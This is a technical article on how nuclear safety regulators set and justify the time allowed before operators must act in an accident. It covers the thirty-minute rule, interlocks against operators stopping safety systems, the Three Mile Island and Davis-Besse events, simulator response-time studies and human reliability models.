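If the probabilistic analysis assumed that operators never act before minute 30, every sequence that requires action by minute 25 would end in failure, however good the alarms and training. The owner might then spend money on those sequences and neglect others that are actually more dangerous. With ONR's best-estimate times, the analysis can credit the local action in the example and include a probability that the crew fails.

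Under IAEA guidance, analysts study an anticipated operational occurrence, a minor upset such as a turbine trip, both realistically and conservatively. In the realistic analysis, they assume that the plant's ordinary control systems work. Operators then usually don't need to act, and if they do, analysts assume a realistic response time. In the conservative analysis, analysts take no credit for any help from the ordinary controls, and they apply the same delay before operator action as in a design-basis accident. The realistic analysis shows whether the plant can handle the upset without its safety systems, and the conservative analysis shows whether those systems are sufficient if it cannot.

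For accidents beyond the design basis, the IAEA guide allows best-estimate assumptions about what operators could do and when, though analysts may keep some conservative assumptions as far as practicable. It also warns that conservative inputs can produce misleading sequences of events and timescales. For example, if an analyst assumes that nobody adds water for 30 minutes when staff would add it after 10, the calculation may give emergency planners an unrealistic schedule for fuel melting.

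Best-estimate times can still be long. Operators know severe accidents only from emergency exercises and perhaps some simulator sessions, and simulators model such accidents only to a limited extent. ONR therefore wants inspectors to treat claims of early action in severe accidents with "considerable caution". If an owner cannot support such a claim, it should change the claim, the plant or how it runs the plant.

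According to the IAEA, some countries also set fixed delays for equipment that staff have to bring to the reactor, such as mobile pumps. Analysts there can credit this equipment after, for example, 8 hours if it is stored on site and 72 hours if it is stored elsewhere. The owner should justify these times too.

### When operators get credit sooner

ONR expects the owner of a new plant to meet the thirty-minute rule as far as is reasonably practicable. If an older plant's design relies on an earlier operator action, ONR judges that action on its own merits. The owner must first explain why automating the action is not reasonably practicable. The owner must also show that the operators can detect and diagnose the problem, plan a response and act in time, with other work going on and a margin for uncertainty about both the crew and the plant.

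The quality of the task matters as well as the time available. The alarm has to be obvious and unambiguous, the action simple, and the result visible to the operator. Training should concentrate on the decision to act, because operators could hesitate over an action that they rarely take and that may cost the company a great deal of money. A crew that can turn the switch in ten seconds may still wait several minutes in the hope that the action will prove unnecessary.

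The argument for a shorter time can be much stronger outside the reactor control room. ONR gives the example of a crane driver at a nuclear site. If the load begins to move wrongly or an alarm sounds, the driver is already watching and has the controls in hand. Only a few faults are possible, they are clear to the driver, and the response to all of them is to stop the crane. An analyst could reasonably credit this action within seconds or minutes. Waiting half an hour would make no sense, because the rule allows time for diagnosis and the driver needs very little.

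The same reasoning applies to some local actions elsewhere, provided the operator has no conflicting demands and already has the necessary information and equipment. But a field operator who comes across an unfamiliar fault alone faces the same difficulties as a control-room crew, so ONR generally expects the 30 minutes for local diagnosis too. At a nuclear chemical plant, workers may only need to leave to be protected, or to make the process safe first. The owner can claim less than 30 minutes for this if analysis supports the shorter time.

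ESS.8 and ESS.9 also apply to facilities other than reactors, but less strictly. Reactors have many possible faults with overlapping symptoms. The owner of a simpler facility may argue that the thirty-minute figure has little value there, provided the owner gives clear reasons.

### Why thirty minutes

ONR states that the thirty-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need to prepare a response. Such an analysis would give a different answer for each event and each plant, because the time depends on the plant's design and operation and on the support operators have. The American writing group also had no data to justify its particular values.

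ONR keeps the figure because it makes designers provide automatic systems with enough water, power and pumping capacity for the plant to manage by itself for half an hour. The premise is that operators are most likely to make mistakes immediately after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet fully understand the situation. The risk falls as they get time to think.

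This is a good argument for having a minimum time, but not for choosing 30 minutes over 20 or 45. The supporting paragraph to ESS.9 appeals to internationally accepted good practice, but the international texts that ONR cites do not justify that figure either. The IAEA guide gives it as an example, and WENRA's footnote says only that staff need sufficient time to understand the situation and act correctly. The exact figure is a convention, and its widespread use is not independent evidence that it is right.

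Like the older American time tests, a convention can still be useful early in the design, when designers choose the size of tanks and pumps. If they later find that operators need another ten minutes, the owner could have to change equipment it has already bought. ONR accepts conservative assumptions early in the design and expects the owner to test them as the design matures. The convention also makes it harder for an owner to save money on equipment by promising unusually quick operators.

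Allowing thirty minutes does not prove that an action will succeed, though owners and inspectors may treat it as proof. ONR warns that time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one, much as Kozinsky and colleagues argued about the American time tests. Unclear displays or a bad procedure can cause a crew to fail even when it has an hour. ONR's inspectors therefore look at the gap between Tp and T2 to see how much caution the rule adds. In the example, the gap is 12 minutes for the easy diagnosis and zero for the hard one, where operators most need the extra time.

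## Preventing operators from undoing a correct automatic action

Analysts calculate a grace period by assuming that operators leave the safety systems alone, but the grace period doesn't stop operators from interfering. If an emergency pump starts at minute 2 and an operator mistakenly stops it at minute 5, the plant no longer has the half-hour grace period that its owner claimed in the safety case.

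British guidance therefore allows operators to start or restore a safety system early, but restricts when they can stop one. ONR expects the design to make it impossible for operators to disable or moderate a working system during the 30 minutes if a protection signal still demands it. Reducing the flow from a pump would count as moderating it. When owners want operators to step in early for commercial reasons, ONR expects the owners to show that the action cannot negate a safety system that is working correctly.

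An unnecessary start usually loses the owner some production, but an unnecessary stop can cut off the core's only source of water. A design that blocks operators completely, though, would also block the right action. WENRA's level E10.9 therefore forbids the protection system from preventing correct operator actions that are necessary in a design-basis accident.

It is hard to build equipment that satisfies both conditions, because a circuit cannot judge whether an action is correct. It can only detect, for example, that a pressure is below a set value. ONR's rule relies on the continuing signal instead, which works as long as the signal is true. Operators also need to know which situation they are in. Where an owner relies on them to support a safety system early on, ONR wants a clear and direct display of whether a demand has arisen, whether the system has responded correctly and whether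 conditions have exceeded what the system can handle.

### Priority, completion and reset

The 1985 edition of KTA 3501 backs up its limits on manual interruption and reset with rules for the circuits. Sensors compare measurements with limits, a logic stage combines their signals (by requiring two out of three to agree, for example), and a control stage turns the result into commands for pumps and valves. Ordinary operating commands enter the circuit only at the control stage, where protection signals take priority. If an operator tries to turn off a pump with its ordinary switch while the protection system is signaling it to run, the pump keeps running.

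When the safety case relies on operators to start a protective action manually, their command should enter one stage earlier, in the logic. Operators may also have to bypass some protection in certain plant conditions, such as start-up. The circuits must cancel the bypass automatically when those conditions end, so that nobody has to remember to.

The American rules rely on IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to check the circuit diagrams for a "seal-in", a feature that keeps a protective action going until it is complete. For example, if low pressure starts the emergency pumps, their water may soon raise the pressure above the limit again. The seal-in keeps the pumps running after the low-pressure signal has gone, so that they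 don't stop and let the pressure fall again.

An operator must then take a deliberate action to return the system to normal. When engineers voted on the 1980 edition, some asked whether this requirement ruled out automatic termination. According to *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986), the committee changed the text to distinguish controlling a protective action, which can include ending it automatically, from returning the system to normal. A controller could therefore close a feedwater valve when a steam generator is full and reopen it later, while the system as a whole remains actuated.

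For manual starts, the NRC recommends control-room switches that perform every step of the automatic start, including starting the supporting systems and positioning the valves. The manual and automatic paths should share as little equipment as possible, because a fault in a shared part could disable both.

The American rule is weaker than the British one in that a seal-in protects against a brief signal or an accidental touch but still allows a deliberate reset. If the protection signal persists, an operator who deliberately turns the pumps down after they reach full flow could satisfy the American requirement and still break ONR's.

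Not every American plant has to meet IEEE 603. Applications since May 1999 generally must meet the 1991 edition. Plants with construction permits from 1971 to early 1999 may instead follow its predecessor, IEEE 279, and older plants may keep to their licensing basis. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) accompanies a change that adds the 2018 edition to the regulation. In the draft, the NRC staff accept that applicants with advanced reactors, such as those with several passive safety features, may be able to justify alternatives to some of the criteria.

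### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was running at 97% power when the pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated the accident that followed. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser was central to the accident. The pressuriser is a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole circuit.

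| Time after the first pump stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | With the relief valve already open, the reactor trips automatically |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 48 seconds | The pressuriser level begins to rise again while the pressure falls |
| 2 minutes | Two emergency injection pumps start automatically and deliver about 3.8 cubic metres a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to less than 0.4 cubic metres a minute |
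| 5½ minutes | Water in the cooling circuit begins to boil |
| 11 minutes | An alarm signals high water in the containment sump |
| 20 minutes | Instruments show an unusually high neutron count, a sign of steam in the core |
| 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | Operators stop the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking violently |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |
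| 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore strong injection, but only for 18 minutes |

A light in the control room went out when the relief valve lost the electric power that held it open, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. The light showed the command to the valve, not its position. The pressuriser level kept rising, at first because the plant was pumping in more water than it was losing, and later because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the pressuriser. The operators had learned to avoid filling the whole circuit with water, because this makes the pressure hard to control and might cause damage. They took the high level to mean there was too much water, so they cut back the injection and began draining more water.

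The operators should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady temperature that the circuit was leaking. In the first 100 minutes it lost about 121 cubic metres of water, more than a third of its capacity, at an average of 1.2 cubic metres a minute. The full injection flow was about three times this leak rate, but the reduced flow was less than a third of the leak rate. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection.

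The automatic system had worked correctly until then. The operators made their mistake less than five minutes into the accident, when errors would be most likely according to ONR's guidance. The pressure was still low, so a lock tied to the low-pressure signal would probably have kept the pumps running.

A lock that expired after 30 minutes would have been less useful, because the crew still had not recognised the leak by then, despite the sump alarm and the neutron reading. They could have made the same mistake at minute 31, though with far more water already in the circuit. The supporting paragraph in the British principles is better on this point than the 30-minute guidance, because it states, without a time limit, that the design should prevent staff from negating a correct safety action.

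More time did help another crew. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open too. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. For the first twenty minutes, the plant and the operators responded almost exactly as they later would at Three Mile Island. Then Derivan realised what was happening, and the crew recovered. His account suggests that the mistake at Three Mile Island was not unique to that crew.

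### Davis-Besse, 1985

Davis-Besse had a different kind of accident eight years later. Automatic systems caused some of the trouble, and operators made it worse before ending it. For the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), a team interviewed the crew and compared their accounts with the plant's automatic records.

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, with the plant at 90% power, one of its two main feedwater pumps ran too fast and shut itself off. The reactor tripped 30 seconds later. Soon afterwards, the valves in both main steam lines closed unnecessarily, cutting off the steam that drove the second pump. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985), the owner attributed the closure to a pressure wave from the stopping turbine, which made the water-level readings swing widely for several seconds and triggered the circuits that close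 the valves when the level is low.

The plant had an auxiliary feedwater system with two independent sets of equipment for such an event. An operator tried to start both sets manually, as a supplement to the automatic signal. According to the NRC's *Issue 122*, the operator pressed the wrong buttons and sent both sets a false signal of low pressure in the steam generators. Low pressure normally suggests a broken steam pipe, and the correct response is to isolate the affected generator. The controls therefore shut off auxiliary feedwater to both generators. Both auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and shut down automatically, and the isolation valves failed to reopen when the crew needed them.

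To restore the feedwater, the operators had to correct the false signals, open the valves and reset the two pumps. They did much of this at the equipment, outside the control room. Meanwhile, others put into service an electric start-up pump that was not part of the safety system. Both steam generators had essentially boiled dry before any water arrived. The reactor's pressure rose, and the relief valve opened three times. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, the valve was slow to close the third time, which let the pressure fall rapidly and made the recovery harder. Even so, the crew brought the plant to a stable shutdown without major damage or an abnormal release of radioactivity.

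The operator erred by starting a protective action, which the British rule permits. Starting one manually is normally safe, but this one blocked another protective action. KTA 3501 has a separate category for protective actions that can prevent others if they start falsely. Designers should avoid them where possible and justify any that remain. A reactor trip is not in this category, because an unnecessary trip does not stop any other safety system from working.

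A strict lock against stopping safety systems could have made matters worse. While the false low-pressure signals lasted, the closed isolation valves were responding correctly to a current demand, so the rule against disabling a working system would have barred the crew from opening them, although the rule in favour of restoring a failed system would have supported doing so. The crew had triggered the signals by pressing buttons and could cancel them. If two faulty sensors had sent the signals instead, the operators might have had to find the fault before a locked circuit would let any water through.

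The pumps' shutdown raises a similar problem, because a pump that shuts itself off to avoid destruction overrides the demand for water. Under KTA 3501, the protection system should normally suppress this self-protection when the machine is needed, unless the resulting damage would harm plant safety more than losing the machine would. It may be worth letting a pump burn out after it has cooled the core for an hour, but a turbine that flies apart could wreck the equipment around it. If self-protection keeps priority, the standard says it should be very reliable, for example by requiring two out of three sensors to agree.

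### How strong the lock should be

A lock prevents harm when the automatic action is correct and the operators would have stopped it. It causes harm when the automatic action is wrong and the operators cannot correct it in time. If both kinds of harm are equally bad, the lock reduces the risk only if

G × w > F × r

where G is the number of genuine demands a year and w is the chance that operators wrongly stop the system in one of them. F is the number of false actuations a year, and r is the chance that the lock turns one of them into a serious accident.

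Suppose a genuine demand occurs once in 1,000 years, a false actuation occurs once in 10 years, and w is 1 in 100, the figure NRC staff assumed in 1982 for operator failures early in an accident. The lock then prevents one accident every 100,000 years. Because false actuations are 100 times as common as genuine demands, the lock is worth having only if r is below 1 in 10,000.

However, w can be far higher than one in 100 when training leads every crew to the same mistake. Operators at Davis-Besse in 1977, and later at Three Mile Island, at first misread the same kind of accident. If nearly every crew would have cut back the injection, w is close to one, and the lock is worth having if r is below one in 100. Better training would lower w and weaken the case for the lock. Real values would be hard to estimate for a particular plant, but the comparison helps to explain why the same lock does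 not suit every system. A false reactor trip needs no urgent correction, so r is tiny and a strong lock does little harm, whereas a false isolation of all feedwater needs correction within minutes.

Designers can reduce false actuations without giving operators more power to stop genuine ones. The NRC allows designers to delay a seal-in for a set time, or until the circuit confirms that the command is valid, if the system still responds quickly enough. A delay of a few seconds might have kept the swinging level signals at Davis-Besse from closing the steam valves.

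They can also choose a better condition for releasing the lock. At Three Mile Island, a lock that released on high pressuriser level would have let the operators cut back the injection while the leak still made it necessary. A lock that also required the water to be well below boiling, based on its pressure and temperature, would have kept the pumps on during the leak and returned them to the operators' control once the circuit was full and cool enough.

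## What simulator tests show about operator response times

Engineers set the 5-, 10- and 20-minute periods in the American time tests, and the 30-minute period in the European rule, without measuring how long operators take to act. Bott and Haas proposed measuring this in training simulators. Because operators may respond differently in a real accident, they also wanted to compare the results with plant records of similar events, so that designers could correct the simulator times. Oak Ridge attempted both the measurements and the comparison in the early 1980s.

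### Twenty-four crews and ten malfunctions

In one series of tests, Beare and colleagues timed 24 crews from three electricity companies in a simulator that copied the control room of a boiling water reactor, the type in which water boils in the reactor itself and the steam drives the turbine. Most crews had four members, and nearly all members held operator licences. Twelve crews worked at the plant the simulator copied, and the rest came from two other plants.

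The crews were on a five-day refresher course. Instructors mixed ten malfunctions in with the ordinary exercises and did not tell the crews which was coming. A computer scanned the switches four times a second. The response time ran from the first sign of trouble to the first significant control action that the procedures for that malfunction called for.

The table gives the geometric mean, which a few very slow crews raise less than they would an ordinary average. It also gives the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of crews should have acted. The draft had recommended using that percentile.

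| Malfunction | Category | Geometric mean (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) | Time Test 1 in the draft (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater controller failure | II | 12 | 69 | 300 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | II | 7 | 57 | 300 |
| Feedwater pump trip | II | 10 | 55 | 300 |
| Turbine trip | II | 17 | 54 | 300 |
| Condenser tube leak | II | 75 | 322 | 300 |
| Radioactivity in a cooling-water circuit | II | 112 | 297 | 300 |
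| Loss of condenser vacuum | II | 185 | 387 | 300 |
| Loss of all off-site power | III | 12 | 55 | 600 |
| Relief valve stuck open | III | 89 | 350 | 600 |
| Fuel damage | IV | 7 | 22 | 1,200 |

Two of the seven category II events exceeded the draft's five minutes, but neither is strong evidence that five minutes is too short. The 322 seconds for the condenser leak comes from a line the researchers fitted to the data, and the slowest of the 21 crews they recorded took 299 seconds. In the loss of vacuum, four of 19 crews took more than 300 seconds. However, the researchers counted from the fault, whereas the draft counts from the first alarm, and all but one of the crews acted before the alarm. The earliest sign was a gradual fall in generator output on a digital meter, and nobody knows when each crew noticed it.

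The only category IV event, damaged fuel, had the shortest 95th percentile response time, at 22 seconds. Crews could act this quickly without diagnosing the damage because an alarm showed that high radiation had tripped the reactor, and their first action was part of the trip response, which operators know from memory. The draft's 20 minutes are meant for accidents that require some diagnosis, so this test provides little evidence about response times in those.

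Response times depended much more on the particular task than on the event's category. Crews responded quickly when one clear alarm called for one familiar action, and more slowly when they had to look for information. After the condenser leak, they had to check several instruments to find out which of four condensers was leaking. After the relief valve opened, someone had to leave the main control boards to read a temperature recorder on a back panel. Statistically, the malfunctions fell into a fast group of six and a slow group of four, and both groups included category II and category III events.

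Ten events, only three of them in the two rarer categories, are too few to show whether response times depend on severity. But Oak Ridge also tested 34 crews from pressurised water reactors on 21 malfunctions, and *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) reports that response times across the whole programme did not seem to depend on severity.

### Why the slow crews matter

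The fastest of the 21 crews responded to the condenser leak in 15 seconds, and the slowest took twenty times as long. The arithmetic mean was 100 seconds, so a time limit set at the mean would have been too short for seven crews.

The times bunch together at the fast end and trail off into a long slow tail, because a crew can be only a few seconds quicker than usual but several minutes slower. Taking logarithms makes the spread roughly symmetrical. If the logarithm of the response time follows the familiar bell-shaped normal curve, the times themselves are log-normal, and two numbers describe them: the median m, which half the crews beat, and the spread σ of the logarithms. The 95th percentile is then

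t₉₅ = m × e^(1.645σ)

For the condenser leak, m is 75 seconds and σ is about 0.89, so t₉₅ is a little over four times the median. A fault with the same median and half the σ would have a 95th percentile of about 156 seconds, so the designer could allow less than half as much time as for the condenser leak.

Beare and colleagues plotted the response times for each malfunction on paper scaled so that log-normal times fall on a straight line. The fitted lines accounted for 88% to 99% of the variation, and a formal test did not reject the log-normal distribution for any malfunction. But with about twenty crews per malfunction, such a test can miss a sizeable departure in the slow tail, which is the part of the distribution a designer needs.

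### Missed steps

Crews that act promptly can still omit required actions. For eight of the malfunctions, the researchers listed the control operations that the written procedures required in every case and counted how many the crews omitted. The crews made 33 omissions in 614 opportunities, or 5.4%. The draft edition of the standard reference for such rates, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), gave a general figure of 0.3%.

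If a crew had a 5.4% chance of omitting each of the six manipulations in the earlier worked example, independently of the rest, it would miss at least one 28% of the time. That figure overstates the danger because many of the omitted operations were minor housekeeping, and one skipped step could count as three or four omissions if it involved several switches. Still, extra time helps a crew correct an omission only if someone notices it.

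Speed and accuracy had no simple relation. Five of the six fastest crews omitted nothing, but crews tended to make more omissions on the faults they responded to fastest. Beare and colleagues suggested that crews handled those faults from memory and opened the procedures only for faults with slower responses, but the study did not record when crews opened them.

Familiarity with the control room may also have mattered. Crews from the plant that the simulator copied missed 3.1% of the operations, and crews from the second company missed 10.4%. The three crews from the third company missed none, but that could easily be due to chance.

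### Why the recorded times are probably too short

Operators on a refresher course expect things to go wrong. When the feedwater controller failed, eight crews reacted before the alarm sounded, about eight seconds into the fault. The researchers attributed this to alertness and doubted that operators on an ordinary shift would do as well. A simulator also cannot reproduce the fear of a real accident, or the reluctance to shut down a plant that may have nothing wrong with it. Some people take more risks when nothing real is at stake, but this would also tend to make them faster.

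Most of the faults were simple, and timing stopped at the first correct action. None of the exercises included a sequence of manipulations that could test the draft's allowance of 45 seconds per manipulation. The results therefore show much more about how soon a crew starts to act than about how soon it finishes.

The recorded times also depend on crew size. Two or three operators usually ran a reactor of this kind, and the recorded time was that of whichever crew member acted first. If a crew had four members who worked independently and equally well, 47% of individuals working alone would still not have responded by the time 95% of such crews had. Real crew members divide up the panels and talk to each other, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them, but a designer cannot use these times for someone working alone.

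### Comparison with real events

Researchers from Memphis State University searched plant records for real events that resembled the simulated ones. According to Krois and Haas, experienced operators of boiling water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the plant, and their times varied less. For relatively inexperienced operators of pressurised water reactors, the first comparison suggested that simulator times were at least as long as real ones. A later analysis, which used records from the plant that the simulator copied, found simulator and real times more similar.

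In the plant records, operators had often written their log entries some time after the event and rounded the times to the nearest minute, which is too coarse to measure a ten-second response. Many reports had no times. Krois and Haas called the findings "suggestive, though certainly not conclusive".

Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, separated sudden events from gradual ones. In real plants, the gradual events had much longer median response times and a much wider range. This difference did not appear in the simulator. The researchers thought the exercises had left out the variety of circumstances in which real events happen. Across all events, the 95th percentile averaged five times the median.

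If these averages applied to the condenser leak, the median would rise from 75 seconds to about eight minutes and the 95th percentile to about forty minutes, which is far beyond the draft's five minutes and also exceeds the European thirty. But a condenser leak does not need an immediate response, and a crew that sees no urgency may reasonably check again before isolating equipment. Plant records show when operators acted, which can be much later than when they could have acted. For this reason, simulator times should not all be multiplied by six or seven, although using them unadjusted would be equally wrong.

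### Time-reliability curves

Analysts who estimate the risk of an accident want to know how likely a crew is to be too late. A time-reliability curve gives the probability that a crew has not yet diagnosed an event t minutes after the first clear signal. If diagnosis times are log-normal, the curve is

P(t) = 1 − Φ[ln(t/m)/σ]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, ln is the natural logarithm, and m and σ are the median and spread as before.

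The curve that analysts have used most widely did not come from measured times. It is in the final edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, from 1983, and it rests on expert judgement, because there were too few records of crews diagnosing real accidents. These are its nominal values for a control-room crew facing one abnormal event:

| Minutes after the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
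|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

Of 1,000 crews, about 100 would still lack a correct diagnosis at 10 minutes and one would at 30. Suppose an accident that needs a manual action happens once in 1,000 years. If the crew had 10 minutes to diagnose it, they would fail to do so in time about once in 10,000 years. If they had 30 minutes, they would fail about once in a million years. The handbook gives both probabilities an uncertainty factor of ten, so the probability of failure at 30 minutes could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. These probabilities cover only diagnosis, and the analyst adds the chance of a mistake in carrying out the action.

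The value at 30 minutes looks like support for the thirty-minute rule, but it is one judgement agreeing with another. The Oak Ridge data give quite different answers for the condenser leak, depending on whether the analyst adjusts them for real plants:

| Basis | Not done at 10 minutes | Not done at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal fit to simulator times | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Handbook's nominal curve | 10% | 0.1% |
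| Simulator median × 6.5, with t₉₅ five times the median | 42% | 9% |

The first and third rows are times to a first action, which include diagnosis. None of the figures at 30 minutes is reliable. The first extrapolates from a line fitted to 21 crews to an event expected in about one crew in 6,000. The last uses averages over many kinds of event and includes crews that may have been in no hurry. The figures differ by a factor of more than 500, so a designer who quotes a probability from such a curve should say where the curve came from.

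Kozinsky and colleagues tried to predict the distribution of response times from the task itself. Their computer model divided the response into detecting the fault, thinking about it, working the equipment and recovering from errors. Its predictions for a stuck relief valve broadly agreed with plant records, but this was a small test using one event, and the researchers called for more tests.

The human cognitive reliability (HCR) model, from the 1980s, adjusts a standard curve for three types of thinking: using practised skills, following rules and reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. It measures time in multiples of the median response time. With the model's usual parameters, the chance that a crew has still not responded after three times the median is 0.03% for a practised skill, 3% for following a rule and 8% for unfamiliar reasoning. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted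 by the HCR Model* (1990) reports simulator timings that agreed with the basic framework, but also that the results are very sensitive to which of the three types the analyst picks. It questions the model's ways of estimating the median, especially from simulator data.

### Later experiments and current methods

The American industry's Electric Power Research Institute later ran its own operator reliability experiments. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* reports that the work was so laborious that engineers automated it with a system that recorded plant conditions, alarms and operator actions. Observers noted whether the actions were accurate and complete, and the crews explained their actions afterwards. The method the institute developed from these experiments again uses a log-normal curve. Analysts using the method can also use decision trees to assess causes of failure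 other than lack of time, such as misleading indications or a badly written procedure.

In the 1990s, American researchers studied 38 simulator runs by crews from two plants, in two emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover. Several crews succeeded because they worked out for themselves what was happening and what to do next. Their response times alone would not have explained this success.

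More recent programmes have tested the prediction methods. An international group had analysts predict how crews would perform in simulated accidents at the Halden research simulator in Norway. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) then compared such predictions with the performance of crews on an American plant's training simulator, partly to find out why analysts reach different probabilities for the same action.

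The NRC's current general method treats shortage of time as one of two ways to fail. Its origin was a request in 2006 from the agency's commissioners, who wanted either a single model or guidance on which model to use when. In the method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) set out in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, the probability of failure is

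P = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)(1 − P꜀)

Pₜ is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, with both treated as uncertain. P꜀ is the probability that the crew fails even though it has enough time, for example because it misreads the situation or turns the wrong switch.

A hypothetical action with a Pₜ of 10% and a P꜀ of 2% has a total failure probability of 11.8%, nearly all of it from running out of time. If the designer doubles the size of a tank and Pₜ falls to 0.1%, the total drops to 2.1%, and nearly all of the remaining risk has other causes. Doubling the tank again would barely reduce the total unless the crew used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Available time is therefore the main predictor of failure only when it is short. When there is enough time, the owner does better to spend money on displays, procedures and training.

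Older methods remain in use. When engineers at the Gösgen plant in Switzerland described an update of their risk model in 2025, they still preferred the handbook's method for both diagnosis and action. They acknowledged its limitations, including its simple generic time curve.

### Choosing a time for one plant

An owner could replace the general figures with times from its own crews, but few plants have enough crews to measure a 95th percentile directly. If a plant tests six crews, there is a 74% chance that none of them is slower than the true 95th percentile. With the 24 crews at Oak Ridge, the chance would still be 29%. A plant would need to test 59 crews to bring the chance below 5%. An owner with six crews has to either fit a curve to their times or use the spread from a larger set of tests, and then add a margin.

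The margin also has to cover the difference between the simulator and the plant, which is the larger uncertainty. In a hypothetical case, simulator crews have a median response time of 4 minutes and a σ of 0.6, so the 95th percentile is 10.7 minutes. If 25 minutes are available, the action still passes when crews in the plant take twice as long. If they take six times as long, the 95th percentile is 64 minutes, far more than the time available. The plant's owner could narrow this uncertainty with records of similar events at the plant, or with unannounced exercises, for which operators are less prepared.

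No single time would fit even the ten faults at Oak Ridge. If the 95th-percentile times were seven times longer in a real plant, crews would need a little over six minutes for the feedwater pump trip and about 38 for the condenser leak. A thirty-minute rule would give them far more time than they need for the pump trip and too little for the leak. The data support setting a separate time for each action at each plant, with a larger margin where there is less evidence.

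## How the American regulator reviews a switch from automatic to manual action

The NRC has no general minimum time for operator actions. When a plant owner wants to replace an automatic actuation with a manual one, or to give operators less time for an action that is already credited, NRC staff judge that specific action at that plant. The agency tried to adopt a general time test but dropped it after its advisers rejected the numbers.

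### Generic Issue B-17, 1978 to 2000

The NRC keeps a numbered list of generic issues, which are safety questions that affect many plants. Item B-17, from 1978, called for a time criterion for deciding which operator actions plant owners must automate. In 1981, reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures raised nearly the same question, which became Issue 27. The staff later combined the two issues.

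In 1982 the staff estimated how much risk a time criterion would remove, to decide how urgently to work on one. They assumed the failure rates described earlier (10⁻⁴ per demand for automatic controls and 10⁻² for operators under early stress). They also assumed that operator error caused 40% of the total risk from American plants, half of it early in accidents and half later.

The NRC staff measured this risk in man-rem, the sum of the radiation doses to everyone exposed. They estimated a total of 280,000 man-rem for all plants over their remaining lives, of which operator error accounted for 112,000, or 56,000 in each period. A time criterion would prevent 2,800 man-rem in the early period and 5,000 in the later one. It would cost $72 million, mostly for new equipment at 143 plants, or about $9,200 for each man-rem prevented. It would also mean one fewer core melt in 2.6 million years of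 reactor operation. The staff gave the issue medium priority.

The calculation probably understates the benefit. The figure of 2,800 comes from multiplying 56,000 by one tenth, the share of early actions that operators carried out, and by one half, the share of those that new rules would automate. But the 56,000 already covers only operators' errors, so the factor of one tenth appears to count the operators' small share twice. Without that factor, and the matching one for the later period, the same assumptions give a saving of about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times the original total. The staff thought a more detailed analysis could change the result by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction.

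In 1995 the staff proposed to resolve B-17 with a regulatory guide, a document that describes methods the NRC accepts. The guide would have endorsed the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American standard for operator response times. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent expert panel that Congress created to advise the commission, opposed this. In its letter *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995), the committee found "no technical basis" for the standard's minimum times in the material the staff had presented. Comparisons with simulator exercises did not show that the times were conservative enough, and the standard did not cover advanced plants. Three members added that the staff had relied partly on the industry's operator reliability experiments, although these had no independent peer review and the staff had no access to the data.

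A year later the staff issued a new draft that still endorsed the standard. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996) asked the public to comment on the committee's objections and send any supporting data. The staff eventually agreed to consider other ways of closing the issue.

The ACRS stated its objection more mildly in a second letter, *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), saying that the standard's technical basis had not been available for review. An owner or a standards body could resolve that objection by releasing the basis, but only if one exists. The standard's history supports the harsher objection that there was no basis, since the 1994 edition kept the diagnosis times that the writing group had originally chosen without data.

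By 2000 the staff had a different argument for closing the issue. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had set minimum staffing levels and made operator training and licensing stricter, including the use of simulators that copied the operators' own plants. Plants had adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, and each had completed an Individual Plant Examination, a study of its own accident risks. The staff concluded that these measures addressed the concern and that more automation would not be worth its cost. The committee agreed, and the NRC closed both issues without new requirements.

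These measures should make operators less likely to fail, and a plant's own risk study can show which manual actions matter most there. But neither the measures nor the study can establish how many minutes are enough. The study itself depends on an estimate of how often crews run out of time, and the evidence for such estimates was also poor. Owners and regulators therefore continued to decide the question plant by plant, a practice the standard's writing group had hoped to end.

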